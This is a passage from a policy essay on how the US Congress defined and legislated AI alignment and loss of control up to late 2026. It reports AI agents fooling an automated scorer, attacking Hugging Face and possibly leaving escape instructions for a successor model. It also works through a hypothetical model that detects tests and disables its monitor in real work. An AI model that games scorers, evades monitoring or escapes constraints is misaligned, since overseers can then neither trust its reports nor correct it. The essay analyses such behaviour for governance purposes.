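- operates beyond the scope they intended;
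- pursues goals other than the ones they intended;
- subverts oversight or shutdown;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

The clause about goals keeps the alignment problem almost intact. If nobody told the cleaning robot to leave its lens uncovered, it breaks no instruction or rule by covering the lens. But it is still pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, so the bill's definition applies.

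The other clauses cover much more than the usual meaning of loss of control, and only the last clause requires harm. On a literal reading, a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when its user asked for three is a loss-of-control scenario, because it has behaved contrary to its instructions. The bill uses the definition mainly to decide what the Energy Department should study, which limits the effect of this breadth. If Congress copied the definition into a law that fined companies for each scenario, almost every developer would violate that law every day.

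Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research defined scheming for senators as deception in pursuit of a model's own goals. Under the bill, deceiving designers or operators is enough, whatever the motive, but the model must deceive humans. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, so the department might have to classify their conduct as loss of control instead.

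The list of "adverse AI incidents" includes scheming and loss of control, along with weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A senator who cares about jobs and one who fears extinction can both support such a list. But the department would have to study misalignment alongside labor economics, with no guidance about which comes first.

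Two of the bill's other definitions do not fit the problem well. It defines AI as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", but the danger in the goals clause is that a system may pursue objectives no human defined. It defines superintelligence partly by the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, so a system that outperformed people at everything but could not modify itself would not qualify. Including danger in the definition was a change from the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017, which eight years earlier had treated general AI only as a level of ability.

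### Crimes, products and brakes

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) focuses even less on a model's goals and more on harmful events. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen is if a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

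That phrase resembles Krishnamoorthi's "laws that apply to humans", but it avoids one problem with his wording because the model does not have to obey the law or face a court. The bill uses the crime only to describe what happened and places the duties on the developer. It also treats "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, but its definitions do not explain the term, while Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gives seven explanations of it.

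At the *Rogue AI* hearing, Hawley left the model's goals out of his argument. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to Roll Call. On this view, a hospital whose computers crash because of a misaligned agent has the same claim as one whose computers crash because of an ordinary bug, and it does not have to prove what the AI system's goals were. But a misaligned model gives no one a reason to sue until it hurts someone.

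Other lawmakers treated the problem as familiar kinds of failure. In a letter requesting hearings from the Speaker, Rep. Casar's office asked what "failures or potential negligence at the companies" had led to the incidents of 2026. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, mentions systems that evade human oversight as a reason for companies to report to the government. The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on whether a company can turn off its system. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall said in support of that bill, in a release from Rep. Lieu's office. The comparison suits a system that does not try to prevent its operator from turning it off.

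### Committees and titles

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which Chuck Schumer and three colleagues formed in 2023, wrote that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". Several chairs could therefore claim jurisdiction over it, and each tended to present it as a version of the issues their committee already handled.

A Judiciary subcommittee held the best-known hearings of 2023, with titles such as *Principles for Regulation* that implied Congress would make rules. In May 2025, Altman testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The following month, the House committee on China held a hearing subtitled *Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. By 2026, homeland security committees in both chambers were treating AI as a threat.

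The pattern is real, but it has exceptions in every year.

| Year | Hearings that fit | A hearing that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Senate Judiciary, on rules and regulation | House Science, *Advancing Innovation in the National Interest* |
| 2025 | Senate Commerce and the House China committee, on winning a race | House Judiciary, on overriding state AI laws |
| 2026 | House and Senate homeland security, on cyberattacks and rogue agents | Senate Commerce, *Less Hype, More Help* |

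The chairman of the House Science Committee opened the June 2023 hearing by calling AI a generational opportunity. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *AI Hearings* (2025), describes the House Judiciary session that September, where Republican witnesses argued for federal preemption. The full title of the 2026 Commerce hearing referred to AI that "Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". "Safety" here meant a benefit AI would provide, whereas Bengio and Russell had used the word for something AI might lack. Industry witnesses at the hearing presented AI as a way to fill labor shortages and save lives, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026).

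Changes in who chaired the committees explain part of the pattern. Blumenthal could schedule hearings on regulation in 2023 because Democrats controlled the Senate, and Ted Cruz could schedule one on winning the AI race after Republicans took over. Hawley held the *Rogue AI* hearing in a subcommittee that usually deals with disasters and the census, probably because he chaired it.

Titles can still influence a debate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they turn choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of survival. The June 2025 hearing is mixed evidence for this. Mowshowitz found that most of the talk was about democracy beating authoritarianism. But according to Transformer, members showed an awareness of AGI that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. A title about China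 drew members to the hearing, where some asked about loss of control.

The title of the closed Senate forum in December 2023 included "alignment", but none of the hearing titles in the table do. The nearest equivalent in those titles is "rogue", which describes a system that has already misbehaved.

### Two House sessions in 2026

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called *Artificial Intelligence and American Power*, where members raised largely unrelated concerns. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces an article describing the discussion. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's use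 in the war with Iran and its energy use. Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress ignored what was coming.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, did not think AI would kill anyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

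John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, came closest to the question of alignment. He worried that an AI system might prevent American forces from taking lethal action because the model had reached its own conclusion about what was moral. Krishnamoorthi wanted AI to follow human values, but McGuire's concern was that a system doing so might disobey orders. A bill that required AGI to be aligned would have to specify which should take priority.

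Seven weeks later, on June 4, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a narrower hearing on AI and cybersecurity. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript. The chairman, Tennessee Republican Andy Ogles, described AI agents as software that "plans and acts on its own across our networks" and called them a new attack surface, meaning a set of openings for attackers. He asked members to imagine a Chinese government hacker with a model that finds flaws faster than any human team. Sandra Joyce of Google said her company had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

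These opening statements described an agent's independence as dangerous mainly because an enemy could exploit it. Brockman had similarly described misalignment to the House in 2018 as something hackers might cause. On July 11, five weeks after the hearing, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any enemy directing them.

This approach leaves out whether an agent caused a security flaw on purpose. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, said that in his company's data, 13 percent of the code changes AI agents produced contained security flaws. Giving agents the right context at the planning stage, he said, cut the flaws by 60 percent. An agent that introduces a flaw by mistake has a problem of skill, which better instructions may fix, while one that does so on purpose would be misaligned. Cable's figures don't separate the two. A security team can reasonably fix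 either kind of flaw without asking about motives, but it would need to ask before trusting the agent with another job.

### What studies of congressional language have found

Researchers have only begun to study how members of Congress talk about AI. *C-QUERI* (2025), which introduces a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, states that nobody had systematically collected or analyzed them before. The studies that focus on AI cover different questions and are hard to combine.

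In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed all six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages by theme and found three recurring beliefs, none of them about alignment: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with national values.

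Leach also noticed that senators repeated the industry's hopes without its caveats. Altman had said OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but two months later Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach does not count how often each belief occurred, so her paper cannot show that these three dominated. Her claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry is also doubtful. In one passage she counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but in another she gives the number of witnesses as 21, which is consistent with her appendix and would make the industry's share just under half. The appendix also labels Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly from the industry, though both asked for strict rules.

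Someone looking for different material in the same hearings can find it. *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the passages about existential risk from the July 2023 hearing. Its author expected a handful of quotes and was surprised by how many there were. Neither approach measures how much of the hearing was about each subject.

Studies that used software covered more ground but reported less about what the words meant:

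| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) | An AI model sorted testimony from 28 hearings in 2023 by topic | Attention moved from a new agency toward rules for particular sectors; Republicans talked more about China, and Democrats more about discrimination, misinformation and labor |
| *What Washington Says About AGI* | Claude searched for each member's public statements and GPT-4o scored them | About 20 members took AGI seriously; the search found no substantial quotes from 151 |
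| NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* | A journalist built a database of members' views | Nearly 70 percent of Republicans were generally positive and nearly 60 percent of Democrats generally critical |

Chamber of Progress is a technology industry group, and its announcement gives no percentages. It found a shift toward rules for particular uses, which IBM had asked for. The second study, a LessWrong post, is independent of the industry, but its author calls the scores noisy, and some are generous. For example, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, counts as taking AGI seriously because he said AI will be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could say without believing in AGI.

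NOTUS measured general attitudes, which do not predict a member's view of misalignment very well. Hawley is a Republican and one of the industry's harshest critics. A more useful study would count how often members in the question-and-answer dataset asked what a system was trying to do, rather than what it had done or who should pay.

### Did lawmakers translate the problem or replace it?

People who favor the legal versions can argue that Congress has made the problem manageable, because an agency can enforce rules about records, tests and reports but not about a model's goals. Chris Meserole, head of the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, told the House in June 2026 that securing frontier AI "doesn't require starting over", because controlled access, continuous monitoring and tests by simulated attackers still apply. Waiting for a scientific answer also has drawbacks. In a commentary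 on Obernolte and Trahan's negotiations, LawAI described officials who had to respond to an AI company in a hurry, using powers not designed for frontier AI and giving the company no due process.

The opposing view is that Congress is now addressing several problems its institutions can already handle instead of an unsolved scientific one. If Bourgon was right that general AI needs a new approach, a company could build a system that nobody can control even if it filed every report on time.

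*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects the starting point of both sides. It argues that alignment is a requirement for a system, like a specification for a bridge, and that meeting it does not make the system safe. Developers who equate the two can call a system safe because it does what they intended. Megan Garcia's account of companion chatbots is an example, since she believed the companies intended to make children dependent. On this view, Congress was right to write about harm instead of goals.

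### A model that behaves well only when it detects a test

In September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo warned senators about something close to the following hypothetical case. A developer runs 1,000 tests in which a model could finish its task faster by switching off the software that monitors it, and it never does. In ordinary work inside the company, the model switches the monitor off in five of every 1,000 tasks. It can tell the tests from the real work, and nobody has noticed yet.

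Under Christiano's definition, the model is misaligned throughout, even during the tests it passes. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would pass them the same way, by recognizing that it is being tested.

Krishnamoorthi's bill would presumably forbid a model that hides its objective during testing, but an official who checked the model's values by testing it would approve it. The Risk Evaluation Act covers such a model on paper, since it counts hiding "true capabilities and objectives" as scheming even if no one is harmed, but the Energy Department would still have to discover the hidden objective. That bill calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible, without specifying who should be blind. If the testers do not know whose model they are testing, the results will be fairer to the companies. The tests would catch this model only if it could not detect that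 it was being tested, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

The FRONTIER Act excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion makes sense because otherwise a company that looked hard for deception would have to report every instance it elicited, while a company that did not look would have nothing to report. The exclusion does not cover this model's behavior in ordinary work, so switching off the monitor there could be reportable, but only if it also demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer could argue that an agent cutting corners on a coding task does not demonstrate such a risk.

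Hawley's plan applies only after someone is hurt. A company that had read its model's reasoning and found the model discussing whether it was being tested would then look more reckless than a company that had never checked. Strict liability would remove that incentive not to check.

Regulators have dealt with a similar product before. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without attributing any goals to the cars. This supports the case for translation, because a law requiring developers to monitor ordinary use and keep the records could similarly reveal the five cases in 1,000.

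The comparison with Volkswagen fails once someone has caught the model. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software, so prosecutors could look for the people responsible and the company could change the code. Nobody wrote the model's behavior, so its developer has no line of code to delete. Training the model on the cases that monitoring found might fix the behavior, or might teach the model to recognize monitoring as well. To know which had happened, the developer would have to find out what the model was trying to do, which the legal definitions had left out.

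The legal versions of alignment are therefore useful in this example as long as officials treat a passed test as weak evidence, but dangerous if they treat it as permission to release the model. Maria Cantwell's framework is more vulnerable to this mistake than the Risk Evaluation Act, because her framework makes release depend on an audit, while the Act does not require good results. Her auditors could reduce the danger by examining records of ordinary use inside the company, where this model misbehaves, and by refusing to certify the model's goals based on tests alone.

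## What the hearings changed

Maria Cantwell published her framework a week after the *Rogue AI* hearing, but the hearing may not have prompted it. She had raised the Hugging Face breach in July, and OpenAI's disclosure would have given her a reason to act even if no witness had testified in September. Most claims about the influence of AI hearings are hard to establish because other events could also explain what followed.

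### How to judge an effect

A hearing deserves credit for a change if the change followed it, probably would not have happened without it, and is not better explained by an incident, a resignation, an election or lobbying. Sometimes there is also evidence of the hearing's influence, such as a sponsor citing a witness or a bill containing a witness's unusual proposal.

The Senate had begun working on AI before Sam Altman testified on May 16, 2023. Michigan Public's *Congress wants to regulate AI* (2023) reported the day before his testimony that Chuck Schumer had already met at least 100 experts. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, Republican senators had agreed to join Schumer's group before Altman appeared. They also knew that Altman would ask for regulation, so the hearing may have influenced them before it took place.

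The hearing on September 30, 2026 was more a result of alarm about AI than a cause of it, because it came weeks after other events had already prompted action in Congress. People familiar with the talks between Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for them, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The day after he resigned, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation. The Hugging Face incident had prompted changes to bills even earlier. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to that bill.

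The GUARD Act on children's chatbots, which followed the parents' testimony, is still the best example of a hearing that helped produce a bill. No bill on alignment is as clearly linked to witness testimony.

### The statutory record

Congress had not enacted a general safety law for frontier models by early December 2026. Its first serious attempt grew out of the 2023 hearings and forums. According to the Congressional Record, Schumer told the Senate in January 2024 that, thanks to the forums and the committees, it had "come very far in understanding how AI works". He called AI legislation one of the Senate's top priorities for the year.

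In May 2024, Schumer's working group published a 31-page roadmap. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation and made few calls for explicit guardrails, IAPP reported. The roadmap also largely avoided the threat to humanity, according to Roll Call (2024), although Schumer had devoted a forum to that subject five months earlier. Bengio, Russell and Bourgon took part in that forum but had little visible influence on the group's recommendations.

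Some senators wanted to go further. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. These are mostly dangers of misuse, and even the senators most worried about catastrophe did not center their plan on the risk of a model resisting its developer.

Committees in both chambers approved bills to write the government's AI Safety Institute into law. Axios (2024) reported that the Senate version had broad support from both parties and from industry, but that Cruz saw it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. At one committee session he proposed replacing it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order on AI and anything similar, but no other senator supported him. After Republicans won the November 2024 election, Schumer said Senate Republicans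 had walked away from more than a year of work.

Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said that nobody had offered him a substantive objection to it. If he was right, more testimony would not have saved it. Hearings can inform senators, but the bill's opponents had a political reason to wait, and the election gave them the votes.

Several narrower measures did become law. Most were part of the annual defense authorization act, which Congress passes every year and members therefore use to carry smaller proposals:

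- The act for 2021 included a national AI initiative and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.
- The act for 2025 set a policy that AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- The act for 2026 told the Defense Department to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

The first of the three defense act provisions came before the 2023 hearings. The nuclear policy resembles a bill that Ted Lieu and Ed Markey introduced in April 2023, before Altman testified. The Defense Department's committee loosely resembles the one that Cantwell and her colleagues proposed in 2017, but it advises the military instead of the Commerce Department. None of the three provisions requires a private developer to show that its model is aligned or under control. Outside the defense acts, the TAKE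 IT DOWN Act of 2025 dealt with explicit images.

The act for 2027 was close to passing. The House approved its version in July 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8.

The *Rogue AI* hearing may have influenced the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published around the start of December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn had asked for evaluators inside the companies, Paul Ohm for strict liability, and Daniel Kokotajlo for limits on the resources that go into AI research. The draft contains a version of each. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the Commerce Department's testing office could limit how fast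 capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. Before December, no major bill had contained a limit of that kind.

Three matches are stronger evidence than one, but the same ideas could have come from elsewhere. In his essays of September and November, Dario Amodei had called for evaluators with employee-like access and for a speed limit on self-improving AI. Legal researchers had been arguing for strict liability. A statement from the sponsors about their sources would help settle the question.

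### Federal executive measures

Presidents can act without 60 votes in the Senate, and Joe Biden and Donald Trump both did. The table lists each of their measures with earlier testimony and another event that could explain it.

| Measure | Date | Earlier testimony | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company commitments | July 21, 2023 | Altman, May 16 | A White House meeting with company leaders on May 4 |
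| Biden's executive order on AI | October 30, 2023 | Altman; Bengio and Russell, July 25 | The White House's work on the July commitments |
| AI Safety Institute | November 1, 2023 | The same | Britain's AI summit that week and its plan for its own institute |
| Repeal of Biden's order | January 20, 2025 | The *Insiders' Perspectives* hearing, where witnesses asked for more rules | A promise in the 2024 Republican platform |
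| Renaming of the institute | June 2025 | Altman and other executives, May 8 | JD Vance's Paris speech that February |

In the July 2023 commitments, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, to protect them from theft, and to share information about risks. Bengio and Russell testified four days later, so their testimony could not have prompted the promises. Altman had asked for testing and outside audits when he testified in May, but the White House had already called company leaders to a meeting twelve days earlier. The success of ChatGPT and the worry that followed it more likely led to both the hearings and the commitments.

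Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Altman had told senators that computing power was the easiest basis for a threshold, though researchers had discussed such thresholds before he did. After the order was revoked, the same number appeared in Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act and in the laws of California and New York. The order's influence on the wording of later rules is therefore easier to document than that of any hearing.

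The Commerce Department placed the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to design voluntary standards. The parties agreed on creating it, according to Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024), though some Republicans thought its remit was too broad. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

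The administration hardly needed the hearing to persuade it to drop the word "safety" from the name. The change came less than a month after Altman and other executives asked the Senate for light regulation, but Vice President Vance had already told the Paris summit in February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

The administration moved back toward oversight in 2026. It introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to AFP's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Companies signed the Joint Commitment on September 29, the day before the *Rogue AI* hearing. The president's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported. Helen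 Toner had asked senators for independent auditors in 2024. If the companies meet the deadline, they will have adopted part of her proposal without legislation, though the incidents are a likelier reason than her testimony.

### State laws passed while Congress deliberated

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of such risks. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, which imposes similar duties starting in 2027.

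SB 53's whistleblower protections resemble those William Saunders and Toner had asked senators for a year earlier. But California had its own reasons to act. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape SB 53. Fei-Fei Li, who had testified to the House Science Committee in 2018, co-led the group.

Congress's main contribution was to leave states room to regulate AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. If it had kept the moratorium, California would have had to weigh SB 53 against federal broadband money. That vote did more for state AI safety laws than any testimony about alignment, though many senators who voted for removal were thinking about children, artists or states' rights.

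California Governor Newsom signed two more AI bills in 2026. SB 813 requires the state to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. LaCasse reported that the deadlines are January 2028 and January 2029. The bills passed soon after the Hugging Face incident, but they address a need Toner described to Congress in 2024, for outsiders to have both access and some proof of competence.

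### What companies disclosed

A hearing can also have an effect by getting a company to reveal something, but few hearings have done this on alignment. The best example, a 2024 statement about OpenAI's weak access controls, came from Saunders, a former employee, rather than from the company.

In 2026 the main disclosures came before Congress asked for them. OpenAI reported its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, and Anthropic reported its own cases on July 30. House Democrats sent their letters on August 10. The letter to OpenAI contained 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). OpenAI's reply left out the logs the lawmakers had asked for. Only the Republican majority could compel the company's executives to testify.

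METR and Redwood Research published far more about the incident than Congress obtained. Their investigators had started work in July, before the letters went out. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the investigation took place "at OpenAI's discretion, on its timeline". In *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026), he called for a law requiring companies to report incidents that occur during internal testing and to preserve the logs.

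Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the early December 2026 hearings on the chipmaker, where lawmakers from both parties questioned him about chips that had allegedly reached China through a customer. Senator Elizabeth Warren afterward accused him of lying to Congress about whether he had counted the chips, according to Hashim and colleagues. Investigators can compare his answer with Nvidia's records. But Altman declined Hawley's invitation in September, so he gave no comparable testimony about when OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped.

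### Evaluators, fellows and research

In 2023, the witnesses on AI safety came mainly from universities and AI companies. Two of the five witnesses in September 2026, Hobbhahn and Chris Painter, led organizations whose main work is testing AI models. This meant senators could ask about test transcripts, after hearing predictions in 2023.

Hearings did not create these organizations. The team that became METR had tested GPT-4 before Altman testified. The *Rogue AI* hearing did not get them access to the companies either. Apollo announced its pilot inside OpenAI seven weeks after Hobbhahn recommended such arrangements to senators, but Amodei and Altman had already promised evaluators more access on September 12. The hearing may have made it harder for the companies to forget that promise.

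Researchers had some influence on Congress before the hearings. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for alignment research, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Such fellows can help a senator choose witnesses and write questions. Critics thought this gave one foundation's worries too much weight, while supporters could reply that Congress had few technical staff of its own. A hearing on AI risk may be partly a result of this funding, so treating it as the cause of later funding would reverse cause and effect.

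Hearings may have shifted research toward subjects lawmakers can use, but this is only an impression. METR's catalogue of 44 incidents suits a committee, but METR needed the same material to judge how risky the companies' agents were, so it would have had reason to compile it even if Congress had not been interested. Comparing the evaluation groups' publications and grants from before and after they began to testify would give better evidence, especially if their staff explained why they chose each project.

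Research can lose precision by the time it reaches lawmakers. Carson wrote that the Hugging Face agents had tried to erase traces of their behavior to hide it from OpenAI's engineers, whereas the investigators had found agents trying to fool an automated scorer. Carson's version is more alarming and easier to follow, but it attributes different goals to the agents.

### The November 2026 midterms

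Democrats won both chambers on November 3. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. He did not think AI had decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributed the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

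An exit poll appears to support the second view, but it is poor evidence that testimony about alignment had reached the public. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters told NBC that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so a person who fears a higher electricity bill from a new data center and a person who fears losing control of superintelligence would both have said yes. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, which suggests that many were thinking about the data centers themselves.

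The industry's own disagreements entered the campaign through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $72.3 million by Gage's count, based on filings up to November 6. Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million of that, and groups that wanted lighter rules spent $27.9 million.

| Groups | Main backers | Results |
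|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists; Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive general-election races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

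Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its own record gives reason to doubt this, because if a promise of AI safety had won these races, the Republicans it backed should have done about as well as the Democrats. Party explains the pattern better, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. The third row is hard to interpret for the same reason, since nearly all the candidates those groups opposed were Republicans.

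The spending may still affect Congress, because members react to what they believe about money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. Hashim expects members to fear the AI industry's groups less as a result. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

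Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator, won a House seat with Public First's support. Congress has never passed a frontier AI law, but when Wiener takes his seat in January, its members will include someone who wrote one for California.

### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats gain control of committees and their subpoena power when Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. By June 2026, a House Democratic panel that included Ted Lieu was already working on AI policies for a possible majority, but Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules.

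The election may have widened that split. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argued in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different types of Democrats had won and that pressure to deliver results on AI was likely to divide them. Lori Trahan, who has revised her FRONTIER Act, thinks Democrats do not have time for a long argument. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), written after the midterms, she urged them to act before 2028.

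Besides her bill and the SAFE AI Act, there is the MONITOR Act from California Democrat Adam Schiff. It would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model, which is close to the license Altman asked for in 2023. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, a long time when the danger is AI that speeds up its own development.

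Several Democrats also want a select committee devoted to AI. Bill Foster of Illinois is leading the effort in the House with Lieu. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, was reportedly open to it. Members of committees that already oversee AI may resist losing some of their jurisdiction.

In the Senate, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Ruben Gallego have called for a similar panel. So has John Hickenlooper of Colorado, in a November 19 letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader. The letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) asks for a "day-one plan" with independent evaluation of models, and suggests that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement. Eric Horvitz mentioned a similar fear to senators in 2016, ten years before it became part of the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats.

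A select committee with subpoena power could obtain the OpenAI records that the 2026 letters did not produce and question Altman under oath. A standing committee could do the same if its chair wanted to, so a new panel would add time and specialized staff more than legal power.

Alignment will have to compete for that time. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a list of the inquiries that lawmakers have announced. Its categories include data centers, surveillance, Elon Musk's companies and the White House's ties to industry, and Nvidia dominates the entries from late November. In October, House Democrats also demanded that Trump preserve his chats with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) described the demand as a preview of the investigations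 to come. These subjects involve named executives, possible lawbreaking and a connection to the president, all of which draw more people to a hearing than an agent's transcripts do.

Passing a law is harder than issuing a subpoena. With 56 seats, Democrats would still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and then Trump's signature. A committee needs neither to ask OpenAI whether one of its models left instructions for the next. Trump said in November that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", but Hashim expects a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in the first months of 2027, partly because Republicans may be more willing to defy the president after their defeat.
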